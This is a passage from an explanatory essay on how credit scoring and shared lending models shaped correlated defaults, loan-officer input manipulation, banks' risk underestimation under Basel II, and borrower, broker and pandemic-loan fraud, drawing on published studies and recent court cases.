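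Li compared this problem to the deaths of a married couple, both aged 50. Whether one dies within a year has little to do with whether the other does, but within a hundred years both deaths are certain. The correlation between the two deaths therefore depends on the period chosen. Li avoided this dependence by using the correlation between the two survival times. Actuaries were already using copulas for couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying.

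A copula joins separate forecasts into a joint one. Let F₁(s) be the chance that one company defaults by time s, and F₂(t) the chance that another defaults by time t. A bank can estimate both from the prices of the companies' bonds. The Gaussian version then gives:

chance that both default by those times = N₂[G(F₁(s)), G(F₂(t)); ρ]

G converts each chance of default into a threshold on the normal curve, as before. N₂ is the chance that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below their thresholds. If each company has a 5 percent chance of default and ρ is 0.20, the chance that both default is 0.52 percent, the same as in the first table. Li showed that J.P. Morgan's existing credit model was, in effect, a Gaussian copula for one period. The method works with any forecasts for the individual companies, but the user has to supply ρ.

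Many of the people who used the formula disliked it. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight financial modelers before the crisis, and four of the five who gave an opinion were critical. They complained that the model needed a different correlation for each slice of the same pool to match market prices, although the correlation is supposed to be a property of the whole pool. Even the fifth, a junior modeler who partly defended the formula, said that it underestimated extreme events. Five opinions are a small sample, but hindsight about the crisis could not have influenced them.

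Banks kept the formula because other banks used it. Traders wanted to record the expected profit on a ten-year deal immediately because their bonuses depended on it. Accountants and risk managers usually allowed this only if the trader had valued and hedged the deal with the market's standard model. A trader with a better model could lose money for years while prices followed the worse, standard one. J.P. Morgan's modelers developed the standard version, and the bank adopted it internally a year later because everyone else had.

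The trading desks that relied on these models lost large sums in the crisis, but not enough to bring down their banks. The ruinous losses came mostly from mortgage CDOs, which the agencies had generally rated with simpler, one-period models. Citigroup lost $34 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

The agencies' models also influenced what went into the pools. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used software to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large AAA slice. Investors demand high yields on securities they consider risky, so this search tended to select securities whose risks the rating model missed. CDOs also bought so many of the lower-rated mortgage slices that they displaced the traditional buyers, who had examined the underlying loans carefully. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that assuming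 a low correlation between defaults helped to make the actual correlation high. Their account is convincing, but interviews cannot establish how much of the correlation arose this way.

### Did scoring make borrowers default together?

Credit scoring may have had a similar effect on ordinary lending, partly by changing which borrowers lenders chose. Suppose half of a lender's customers depend on house prices and half on farm incomes. The asset correlation is 0.20 within each group and zero between them, so the average across all pairs is 0.10. If a new model rates the first group as safer and the lender moves entirely into it, the average doubles to 0.20, even if the model has estimated each borrower's own risk correctly. If competing lenders use the same model, they will all move the same way.

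But scoring can also reduce correlation. It let banks lend to small firms hundreds of miles away, which protected the banks against the closure of a local employer. It also let them lend to riskier borrowers. In the Basel Committee's data on companies, riskier firms had lower asset correlations because they more often failed for reasons specific to them. If the same is true of households and small firms, lending to riskier ones would raise the number of defaults but make them less likely to happen at the same time.

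Another possibility is that borrowers share a risk that no model includes, which economists call frailty. Suppose such a risk makes the default rate 2 percent in half of all years and 8 percent in the other half. A model fitted to a long record will predict 5 percent, which is right on average. If the model treats 1,000 borrowers as independent, it will predict between about 36 and 64 defaults in 95 percent of years, but the actual number will be near 20 or near 80 almost every year.

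Research on large companies suggests that hidden risks shared by many borrowers matter. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) found that known risk factors did not fully explain how defaults by American companies clustered between 1979 and 2004. Hidden common factors were one possible reason, but the forecasts for individual companies might also have been wrong, or one failure might have caused others. *Frailty Correlated Default* (Duffie, Eckner and colleagues, 2009) found strong evidence of hidden common factors, even after accounting for the observable factors that best predicted each company's default. Estimates that left out the hidden factors understated extreme losses on test portfolios by about a factor of ten.

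Those results concern public companies, and the missing risk may be smaller or larger for households. Borrowers whom a loan officer approves are exposed to this risk too, so scoring does not create it. Scoring would make the problem worse only where it replaced people who could see the risk, such as the lenders who once called applicants' employers. If every lender's model leaves out the same risk, no lender has a reason to avoid the borrowers exposed to it.

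People lose their jobs in a recession regardless of who approved their loans, so many borrowers can default together even if scoring has no effect. The wave of mortgage defaults after 2006 therefore doesn't show on its own that scoring raised default correlation. County house prices moved more closely together under shared underwriting systems, but that doesn't show it either, because borrowers whose houses lose value often keep paying.

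The claim that scoring itself made defaults more correlated is therefore an inference from plausible mechanisms. Testing it would require comparing similar loans made before and after lenders adopted scoring, through recessions of similar depth. That would take decades of data, because each year provides only one observation of the common factor, however many loans a lender makes.

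## Loan officers and banks that adjust the inputs

Some issuers of mortgage CDOs searched for securities whose risks the rating model missed. People who use a scoring model every day can get the answer they want more simply, by changing the figures they enter. Loan officers have done this one application at a time. Large German banks seem to have done something similar on a much larger scale once their own risk estimates began to determine how much capital they needed.

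### The case for paying officers to sell

There was a good argument that scoring would prevent this kind of problem. Inderst (2008), in *Loan Origination under Soft- and Hard-Information Lending*, starts from an officer who relies on soft information and has two jobs, finding applicants and judging them. Pay that encourages the first job distorts the second. Suppose the officer earns a wage w, plus a fee f if a loan goes ahead. With probability m, the bank finds out early whether the borrower is going to default, and it pays the officer nothing if so. An officer who thinks the chance of default is d expects (w + f)(1 − md) from approving the loan and w from refusing it. The officer therefore approves whenever

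d < f / [m(w + f)]

If w = 100, f = 10 and m = 0.5, the officer approves anyone whose chance of default is below 18 percent. Doubling the fee raises that limit to 33 percent.

When a score makes the decision, the officer only has to find applicants and type in their details. Inderst concludes that the bank can then pay large commissions without harming the quality of its approvals. Wells Fargo had already moved in this direction by giving its small-business lenders laptops that could approve many loans on the spot, and later by paying community banks a fee for each loan they made through its system. But Inderst assumes that the details officers type in are "hard and verifiable", so the conclusion fails if officers can enter false details and nobody checks them.

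### 442,255 attempts at 242,011 applications

Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a major European bank that made its consumer loan decisions by score. Between May 2008 and June 2010, 5,634 loan officers entered 242,011 applications. The bank's software rated each application from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using a credit bureau score, personal facts such as age, the bank's own records on existing customers, and the income, expenses, assets and debts that the officer typed in.

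The software rejected every application rated worse than the cut-off, and officers could not override it. But they could change an entry and request a new rating. They made 442,255 scoring attempts, an average of 1.83 per application.

Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, based on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether borrowers repaid. They also had little reason to expect anyone to notice repeated attempts. The bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans, but its main records kept only the last attempt on each application. A little-used risk management system stored every attempt, but most officers did not know this.

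In May 2009 a customer applied to borrow €4,000. The officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and existing debts of €23,000, and the software returned a rating of 12, one notch worse than the cut-off. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the rating improved to 11, which passed. The officer then cancelled the application and changed the debts to €19,000, but the rating no longer passed. The officer put the debts back to €10,000 and made the loan. An officer who was only correcting a typing error would have had no reason to return to €10,000.

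The bank had tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 on January 1, 2009, because it was worried about the European economy. It left the officers' sales targets unchanged, so they had to find the same amount of business among fewer eligible customers. Before the change, officers made an average of 2.09 attempts on applications that first received a 14, which passed, and 3.23 on those that first received a 15, which failed. Afterwards, the jump was at the new cut-off, with 1.93 attempts at 11 and 2.76 at 12. Officers made fewer attempts than before on most applications rated 15 or worse, which were now harder to bring within the cut-off.

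Applications that failed on the first attempt improved by an average of 0.61 notches by the last attempt, compared with 0.02 for those that passed the first time. The improvement came from the financial details that officers typed in, while the credit bureau score and the bank's own records barely changed.

### Corrections or inventions?

Repeated attempts could also come from careful officers fixing mistakes. If so, a loan that took several attempts should be about as safe as any other loan with the same final rating. The table shows the share of loans that defaulted within a year.

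| Loans | One or two attempts | Three or more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All loans, when the cut-off was 14 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Loans with a final rating of 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| All loans, when the cut-off was 11 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Loans with a final rating of 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The number of attempts clearly mattered only for loans right at the cut-off, where an extra notch turned a refusal into a loan. An application's first rating predicted default, but later improvements in the rating did not, so the new figures apparently added no information. Customers defaulted more often when officers had re-entered data quickly, and when they had lowered the customer's recorded debts or expenses. Officers needed a document to support added income, but they could leave out a debt without creating a gap in the file.

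Officers could have produced some of this pattern without inventing anything. An officer who corrects only the mistakes that hurt the applicant will make the rating too favorable even if every correction is accurate, and the effect on the bank is much the same as if the officer had invented the inputs.

In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues report that manipulation was widespread among officers and that low performers did more of it toward the end of the year. They estimate that the manipulation reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

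The officers worked in more than 1,000 branches, but the shared cut-off and pay plan pushed their errors in the same direction.

Inderst's argument fails for the figures that officers supplied themselves but holds up better for the rest. Officers made fewer attempts on existing customers, whose ratings depended more on records officers could not alter. Large commissions may therefore be safe when the person who earns them cannot control the inputs and applicants and brokers do not falsify them. The study does not show that the bank would have done better by relying on its officers' judgment. Agarwal and Ben-David found that bonuses for volume can distort that judgment too.

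### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank's capital is the money from its shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Under the Basel II capital rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models' estimates of default in the regulators' formula. A lower estimate let the bank make the same loan with less capital.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines the 45 German banks, out of 1,603 in its data, that chose this approach for their business loans. Supervisors had to approve every model, so each bank moved its loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time. While a portfolio waited for approval, the bank reported default estimates for it, but those estimates did not affect the bank's capital.

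In the waiting portfolios, the banks predicted that 2.6 percent of loans would default within a year, and 2.2 percent did. In the portfolios where the estimates determined capital, they predicted that 1.8 percent would default, and 2.6 percent did. The table divides the second group into quarters by the bank's estimate. The last two columns show the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending.

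| Bank's estimate of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital, using the estimates | Capital, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | about 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.14% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The estimates were proportionally furthest off for the loans that looked safest. A low estimate also saved the most capital on these loans, because under the formula, required capital rises most steeply when the chance of default is small. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

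### Testing the other explanations

The banks underestimated defaults in the portfolios on the new rules every year from 2008, when the data begin, through 2012. In the portfolios still waiting to move to those rules, their estimates were close in 2008 and slightly too high after that. A recession can make honest estimates look too low, but it seems unlikely to explain this difference, or why the underestimates continued during the recovery.

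The two groups of portfolios might also have contained different kinds of firms. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had borrowed from two banks, where only one bank's capital depended on its estimate of the firm's chance of default. Both banks were predicting the same event, since a German firm that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all its loans. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower.

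Supervisors approved the best-tested models first, which made it difficult for banks to produce this result by moving their most optimistic models to the new rules first. The models approved first were also better at distinguishing firms that defaulted from firms that did not. Two further tests used only loans already under the new rules. In the first, banks with less capital to spare gave lower risk estimates for the same firm in the same year. In the second, estimates were less accurate for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Portfolios still waiting to move to the new rules showed no such difference.

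It is harder to tell whether the banks knew their estimates were too low. Suppose several banks assess a firm honestly and produce estimates between 1 and 3 percent. The most optimistic bank is likely to offer the best terms and make the loan, so the loan register will record only its estimate. Behn and colleagues can't rule out that the low estimates were honest ones selected in this way. But a bank that believed its low estimate should have charged a low interest rate, and rates were higher where the estimates affected capital, averaging 8.8 percent against 7.9 percent in the waiting portfolios. That suggests the banks knew about the extra risk, though the researchers had to infer these rates from other records and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

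The low estimates that Behn and colleagues found came mostly with new loans. The banks did not cut their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the new rules, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. Some of the models included judgments about matters such as the quality of a firm's management, and staff may have left out unfavorable ones, though the paper does not accuse the banks of fraud.

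Supervisors had approved these models, and Behn and colleagues doubt that models built by supervisors would have done much better. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Regulators responded with the Basel III reforms of 2017, which set a minimum for default estimates and limit how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. These limits reduce the reward for a low estimate, but they may also make a bank hold more capital against a safe loan than the risk justifies.

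### A second person with different pay

Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied about 76,000 mortgage applications at a major European bank. Loan officers, whose pay depended on volume, could approve safer applications themselves. Riskier ones went to risk managers, who earned fixed salaries and took the blame if too many borrowers defaulted. In one case, the applicants wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed repairs they had not budgeted for and could not have afforded. The loan officer had an incentive to overlook this, but the risk manager turned the application down.

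In May 2009 the bank began sending more kinds of applications to risk managers, which let Berg compare similar mortgages with and without a review. The review cut defaults within two years by more than half. Loan officers could try to avoid a review by changing an application's details, so Berg repeated the analysis with the figures they had first entered and found similar results.

A review by risk managers can halve the default rate even if most of the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Risk managers approved about 80 percent of the applications they saw. Suppose 5 of every 100 applicants would have defaulted, and the review worked only by refusing 20 of the 100. To halve the default rate among the 80 approved, the risk managers would have to catch 3 of the 5 defaulters, and the other 17 people they refused would have repaid. The number of defaulters they caught may be lower than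 3, since loan officers may also have prepared applications more carefully when they expected a review.

Requiring another employee to approve credit ratings can also encourage loan officers to inflate them. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) found this in small-business lending, where the approvers expected the inflation and reversed part of it.

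### Making officers pay for bad loans

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, tested different pay plans on 206 experienced loan officers from Indian banks. The officers judged real applications for small-business loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and were paid under randomly assigned plans. Under the baseline plan, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 for declining. Another plan paid for every approval regardless of outcome, and a third rewarded good loans but penalized bad ones.

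Paying officers for every approval raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points over the baseline. Penalties made officers 11 points less likely to approve a loan that later defaulted, while their overall approval rate fell by less than 4 points. Profit rose by $149 to $176 per approved loan, and the median loan was about $6,400. In a 2011 draft, Cole and colleagues also report that officers who faced penalties were more likely to outperform a statistical scoring model when they had to pay to see more of the file.

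Officers also rated the risk of each application. These ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers told them nobody would review the ratings. Officers whose pay encouraged approval still rated the same applications as safer. Some may have looked less carefully for bad news, and others may have persuaded themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were good. A bank would miss both problems if it looked only for deliberate lies.

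A practical weakness of penalties is that defaults take time to appear. When the researchers delayed payment by three months, officers put less effort into checking applications. Even so, penalties seem to work in ordinary employment. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (Behr, Drexler and colleagues, 2013) studied 240 officers at a European bank that rewarded volume but penalized poor performance. Officers whose existing loans were deteriorating made fewer new loans, and the ones they made were better than average.

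### How officers misused discretion before scoring

Officers gave biased assessments long before they had a cut-off to aim for. Cole and colleagues cite research by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini on an Argentine bank, where officers had an incentive to rate their own loans too favorably unless they expected someone to check the ratings. Berg explains that officers were reluctant to report bad news about borrowers they had handled for years, because such news reflected badly on their own earlier decisions. Moving officers between borrowers reduced the problem.

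Giving loan officers more authority could also make them more honest or more careful. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied reforms in 2002 and 2003 that gave individual officers at Chinese banks more authority over lending. Afterwards, the risk ratings at the bank they examined predicted loan outcomes better.

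An officer who exaggerates a borrower's good character leaves little evidence, because nobody can prove what the officer thought. Changing a recorded debt from €23,000 to €10,000 is much easier to detect if the bank keeps every entry. But a scoring system also makes deception easier, because the officer can keep changing the figures until the application passes instead of guessing how much exaggeration will persuade a manager.

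False entries can also make the next model less accurate. Suppose 100 borrowers owe €10,000, and 5 percent of them default. Another 20 owe €20,000 and default at a rate of 12 percent, but officers recorded their debts as €10,000. A new model fitted to these records will estimate a default rate of about 6.2 percent for people who owe €10,000. It will give honest applicants with that much debt a worse score than they deserve.

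## Fraud by borrowers and brokers against known rules

The loan officers who re-entered data until an application passed could cheat only the bank that employed them. Borrowers and brokers deal with many lenders, so they can try a method that worked at one lender on the next. The method is more likely to work again if the lenders use similar checks.

### One discovery, many loans

Finding a weakness in a lender's checks takes time and some failed attempts, but using it again costs little. Suppose a fraudster spends $20,000 to find one, makes $1,000 from each loan obtained with it, and can get 15 loans from a lender before the lender fixes it. If only one lender has the weakness, the fraudster collects $15,000 and loses $5,000 overall. If 100 lenders use the same rule and each has to discover the problem for itself, the fraudster gets 1,500 loans and makes $1.48 million after the initial expense.

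A shared rule can also help the lenders. If the first 15 bad loans, wherever they occur, lead all 100 lenders to change the rule, the fraudster loses $5,000 again. The danger therefore depends on how long the lenders take to change the rule after a fraudster learns to beat it. That can be a long time, because a loan takes months to go bad, and a borrower who lied about income looks much like one who told the truth and then lost a job. Meanwhile, the fraudster can sell the method to others.

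Fraud also grows because a known loophole attracts people who want to use it. A flaw that affects one application in a thousand this year may affect many more next year. An honest mistake, such as a model underestimating the risk of restaurants, affects only the restaurants that happen to apply.

### Renting a place on a stranger's account

An authorized user is someone whom a credit card holder allows to use the account without being liable for the debt. Since 1975, when the user is the holder's spouse, American rules have required lenders to report the account to the credit bureaus under both names and to consider it when the spouse applies for credit. Women had complained that lenders refused them credit because joint accounts appeared only in their husbands' files. Card companies generally reported every authorized user without marking which ones were spouses, so scoring models could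 not distinguish spouses from other users. FICO traditionally gave authorized-user accounts the same weight as a person's own accounts.

In 2007 companies began to sell access to this loophole. A customer paid to be added to a stranger's account in good standing, and the stranger received part of the fee. The customer never got a card or an account number, but the stranger's years of on-time payments appeared in the customer's credit file.

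In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner tested how much this could raise a score. They added an imaginary account to 232,467 real credit records from 2003. The account was 16 years old and had a $15,000 limit and no missed payments. Their scoring model ranked people from 0 to 100, so a score of 40 meant that 40 percent of people scored the same or lower.

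The rented account raised scores by an average of 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old, about whom the model had little other information, gained an average of 22.4 points from a starting average of 37.9. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved into the next, safer category, but only 7.9 percent of those with two or more recent delinquencies did.

These figures are close to an upper limit, since few accounts offered for rent would have been as good as the hypothetical one. Nobody knows how many people rented accounts, because the bureau files did not show whether an authorized user was a relative or a stranger who had paid to be added. Fitch, a rating agency, had noticed authorized-user accounts in the files of mortgage borrowers who defaulted despite high scores. That is weak evidence of renting, because more than a third of the people in the Federal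 Reserve sample had such an account.

Fair Isaac responded by giving authorized-user accounts less weight in a revised FICO model, which protected every lender that bought the new version. VantageScore, a competing score, excludes these accounts. When Avery and colleagues rebuilt their own model without them, its overall accuracy barely fell, but authorized users with no more than two accounts of their own lost an average of 5.2 points. The records dated from 2003, before the rental companies appeared, so nearly all of these people must have had a genuine connection with the account holder. Changing a shared model to stop fraud can therefore also lower the scores of honest applicants at every lender that uses it.

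### Incomes that nobody checked

Low-documentation mortgages were easier to abuse because borrowers could simply state a higher income. Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Liar's Loan?*, examined all 721,767 mortgages that a large national bank made between January 2004 and February 2008. About 70 percent were low-documentation. Independent brokers, who earned commission and sent applications to several lenders, supplied 72 percent of the bank's mortgages.

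Borrowers who had proved their income were less likely to fall behind on payments the more they earned, but low-documentation borrowers were more likely to fall behind the more income they reported. A higher income is unlikely to cause missed payments, so the most likely explanation is that weaker borrowers exaggerated their incomes more.

To estimate the exaggeration, the researchers used data on full-documentation borrowers to build a formula that predicted income from credit score, age, sex, race and neighborhood. They then applied it to low-documentation borrowers, leaving out the self-employed, who often have honest reasons for lacking pay records. The average low-documentation borrower reported an income 28.7 percent above the prediction, and the median borrower 20 percent. The formula explained only about 7 percent of the variation in income, so it is of little use for judging any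 one borrower. The averages are more reliable, provided that low-documentation borrowers did not earn more than similar people who proved their income. That seems a safe assumption, since borrowers who proved a high income could get better terms.

The table shows how the chance of delinquency changed with each standard deviation of income above the prediction. The estimate in the last column includes the effect of the larger loans and other terms that borrowers could get with a higher stated income.

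| Who arranged the low-documentation loan | Same loan terms | Including the effect on loan terms |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own staff | no clear change | +1.0 points |
| Firms with long-term ties to the bank | no clear change | +3.0 points |
| Independent brokers | +1.4 points | +4.0 points |

The last figure is about half of the difference in delinquency between brokers' low-documentation and full-documentation loans. The data cannot show whether brokers encouraged borrowers to exaggerate their income or borrowers who already meant to exaggerate went to brokers. Among full-documentation loans, borrowers with income above the prediction were slightly less likely to be delinquent, as one would expect if the income was real. The bank charged very little for the extra risk. Low-documentation borrowers paid between 0.08 and 0.30 percentage points more in interest, and brokers' customers paid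 almost nothing extra.

Some borrowers also seem to have aimed for particular numbers, as the loan officers near a cut-off did. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. The average delinquency rate was 20 percent, and borrowers just above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent.

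The exaggeration extended beyond one bank. In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion*, Mian and Sufi compared the incomes on mortgage applications with tax records in about 3,000 ZIP codes. Between 2002 and 2005, incomes on the applications grew two percentage points a year faster than those in the tax records. Richer people moving into poor neighborhoods do not seem to explain the gap. Newcomers to the ZIP codes where it was largest had no better credit scores than existing residents, and these places later had more defaults, slower wage growth and rising poverty.

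The timing helps to identify the cause. Chicago Booth's *How fraud fueled the housing boom and increased poverty* reports that growth in the two measures of income moved together from 1991 to 2007, except between 2002 and 2005 for nonconforming loans, which mostly did not have to meet the stricter requirements of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Automation alone does not explain the surge, because lenders had adopted automated underwriting during the 1990s without breaking the link, and the surge came where they had stopped asking for proof. These data cannot be used to tell how much lying went on before, though, because a steady amount of exaggeration would not show up in growth rates.

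The false incomes also complicated the debate over whether lending shifted toward poorer borrowers during the housing boom. Adelino, Schoar and Severino argued that it did not, relying partly on application incomes. Mian and Sufi maintain that it did when measured with true incomes. Foote and colleagues disagree with Mian and Sufi even after correcting for overstated incomes, so widespread fraud is compatible with either account.

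Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later required lenders to document borrowers' incomes more fully. The rule closed the gap in documentation across the industry, but only after the losses had occurred.

### Pandemic loans and copied applications

Between April 2020 and May 2021, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program distributed $793 billion in loans to small businesses. The government forgave a loan if the business used it to keep workers on its payroll. Private lenders took the applications and paid out the money but bore none of the losses. According to Texas McCombs' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, the lenders collected $38 billion in fees.

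The program used a uniform rule based on reported payroll, not a scoring model, and required little verification. It is therefore a test of what happens when thousands of lenders apply one known rule and have little reason to check the inputs.

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the loan records for four main warning signs: a business that had not registered with its state, several loans to one residential address, improbably high pay per employee, and a job count that conflicted with what the business had told another relief program. Griffin (2022) told a congressional subcommittee, in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin*, that these signs appeared in 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion, out of the program's 11.5 million loans.

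About 12 percent of all loans had at least one warning sign, compared with 23 percent of loans from online lenders. Estimates of the gap between online lenders and banks vary with the calculation. Texas McCombs says online loans were three times as likely to have a warning sign, while Griffin told Congress that they were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent. The warning signs were consistent with other evidence, including felony records, which were more common among flagged borrowers. However, a warning sign does not prove fraud, and some of the flagged businesses were surely honest.

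Haste explains only part of the problem. In 2021, when the need was less urgent, suspicious lending by online lenders was four times as high as at the start of the program. In the final month, a quarter of their loans had a warning sign, and by then they were making more than 80 percent of the program's loans. Some applications were plainly copies. The researchers found 938 loans in downtown Chicago, each for exactly $20,000 and each for "miscellaneous crop farming".

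A later paper, *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024), traced how such methods spread. Among ZIP codes with the same rate of suspicious loans in the program's first round, fraud then grew much faster in those with more Facebook friendships with high-fraud areas. Once the researchers accounted for these friendships, physical distance made no difference. Clusters of identical loans were also more common in counties with strong ties to one another, and members of social media groups about relief money tended to use the online lender that their group discussed most.

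Friends chose the same lender, industry and loan amount. Similar circumstances alone would not easily explain this, although people in similar circumstances often become friends and might commit similar frauds independently. Friendships did not predict who used the two largest traditional banks, where suspicious loans were rare. The pattern fits the arithmetic at the start of this section, in which a few people found what worked and many others repeated it.

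Square and Intuit, two online companies that already had many business customers, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, so online lending was not itself the weakness. Future Nexus' *Study blames fintech for bad data in the PPP program*, a rebuttal from the trade press, points out that existing clients received over 90 percent of large banks' pandemic loans but only 30 percent of online lenders' loans. Banks may have looked more careful because they had checked most of their applicants years before. The difference in suspicious loans between banks and online lenders remained after Griffin and colleagues controlled for many features of the loans and borrowers, but those controls may not capture what a bank already knows about a customer.

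The Cato Institute's *Fintech fraud or federal failure* blames the design of the Paycheck Protection Program, since lenders would get their money however little they checked. A second relief program, the Economic Injury Disaster Loan program, supports that view. The Small Business Administration ran it directly, and the agency's inspector general judged that $136 billion, a third of what the program paid out, had gone to potentially fraudulent recipients. The inspector general put the total for both programs at more than $200 billion, which leaves at least $64 billion for the Paycheck Protection Program, close to the researchers' figure.

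Simple checks would have stopped some of this fraud. The 2024 paper cites research by Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, who found that stricter paperwork for loans above $150,000 in 2021 reduced fraud without unduly burdening applicants.

### Borrowers who do not exist

Some fraudsters invent a borrower instead of overstating a real person's income. They often combine a genuine identification number with a false name. Credit bureaus are vulnerable to this because they rely only on records that others send them. Once an invented person has a file, each new lender may take the file as proof that the person exists. A loan officer who expected to meet the borrower, or to know someone who had, would have been harder to fool this way.

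Losses from invented borrowers are hard to count because no real person receives an unexpected bill and complains, and the lender may record the loan as an ordinary default. The pandemic programs give some idea of the possible scale, though they involved invented businesses as well as invented people. The inspector general's total for the disaster loans included $20.5 billion to applicants with duplicated or invalid employer identification numbers, some of which may have been clerical errors. Some identity checks were very weak. Texas McCombs reports that files for fake businesses contained photographs of Barbie and Ken dolls as identification.

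Generative AI could make such fraud cheaper and harder to spot. It can produce a convincing pay slip or photograph of a person who doesn't exist, and vary each copy slightly. Anyone who sorts a list of loans will notice 938 identical crop farms in Chicago, but 938 applications with varied trades, amounts and documents would not stand out. A document that looks right is therefore becoming weaker evidence, and lenders have more reason to confirm incomes directly with employers or tax authorities.

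### Tricolor and the lenders behind the lender

Lenders can deceive their funders in a similar way. Tricolor, a Texas company that made car loans to people with poor credit, went bankrupt in 2025. It had raised money from banks and bond investors by pledging the loans as collateral, and these funders relied on Tricolor's data about them.

The Justice Department charged four executives in December 2025 over an alleged scheme to falsify that data. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the indictment alleges that Tricolor began in 2018 to pledge the same loans to several funders at once and to alter the records of bad loans so that the loans appeared to qualify as collateral. The government says Tricolor owed its lenders about $923 million when it filed for bankruptcy.

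In August 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of bonds to investors, brought its own case against three of the executives. It accuses them of putting dead loans into bond pools and hiding a collateral shortfall of roughly $800 million (Romero, 2026, *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole*).

Two finance executives pleaded guilty in December 2025 and agreed to cooperate. The former chief operating officer later changed his plea from not guilty to guilty, according to Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*. The founder, Daniel Chu, has pleaded not guilty and asked the judge to exclude evidence from searches of his communications.

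A funder can examine its own data file closely and still miss a double pledge. Suppose three banks each advance $8,000 against the same $10,000 car loan. Each bank's file shows a sound loan with a margin of safety, but the company has borrowed $24,000 against it. The banks would discover this only by comparing their lists or checking who holds the original contract. Phoning a sample of the car buyers could also have exposed loans that nobody was repaying.

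The same weakness can occur outside credit scoring and with collateral other than loans. In a separate case, the Justice Department's *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* describes similar allegations of fake collateral and assets pledged two or three times at First Brands, a maker of car parts. In both cases, the funders allegedly received false records and lent on them, which did not require anyone to outwit an algorithm.

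### More fraud, or the same fraud in fewer places?

Local lending had its own kinds of fraud. Where one officer interviews the borrower, approves the loan and keeps the file, a dishonest borrower needs to win over only that officer. A dishonest officer can lend to a relative on generous terms, or to a customer who does not exist, and then control most of the evidence. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, cited in a 2024 paper by Griffin and colleagues, found that financial misconduct spreads among people in the same office. But a corrupt officer in one town is of no use to a fraudster in another, and central scoring takes away much of that officer's power.

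Pooled data also expose frauds that no local officer could see. An officer with a single application cannot know that nine other businesses claim the same house as their address, or that an applicant who reports no employees reported ten to another relief program, as many pandemic borrowers did. In the disaster loan program, the inspector general flagged $55.7 billion because of shared or suspicious internet addresses, and another $31.7 billion because of warning signs such as several loans going to one bank account. The same agency oversaw both pandemic programs, so it could have compared many of the applications before paying. Most of the comparisons came afterwards, and according to Texas McCombs, the agency has recovered only $28 billion.

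Nobody has a consistent measure of lending fraud that reaches back before credit scoring, so it is impossible to say whether fraud rose as a share of lending. Older frauds are also more likely to have gone unrecorded, which would make any increase look larger than it was. Fraud clearly rose in particular markets, such as nonconforming mortgages between 2002 and 2005 and online pandemic loans in 2021. The pandemic total was so large partly because the government was giving away so much money so quickly, which required no change in underwriting technology.

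There is better evidence that fraud became more concentrated. In both markets, it exploited one missing check and grew until that check was added. A lender's past losses are therefore a poor guide to its exposure. A rule can have a low fraud rate for years because it is sound or because nobody has yet found a way around it, and the lender's records look the same in either case.

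## Software errors that reached every decision at once

Most of the failures described so far involved software that worked as its designers intended. The rating agencies' assumptions about correlation were wrong, for example, but their programs applied them correctly. A programming error makes software calculate something its designers did not intend. The error affects every case that depends on the faulty calculation from the first day the software is in use, without anyone having to find and exploit it, as a fraudster must with a weak rule.

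### Three weeks of wrong scores at Equifax

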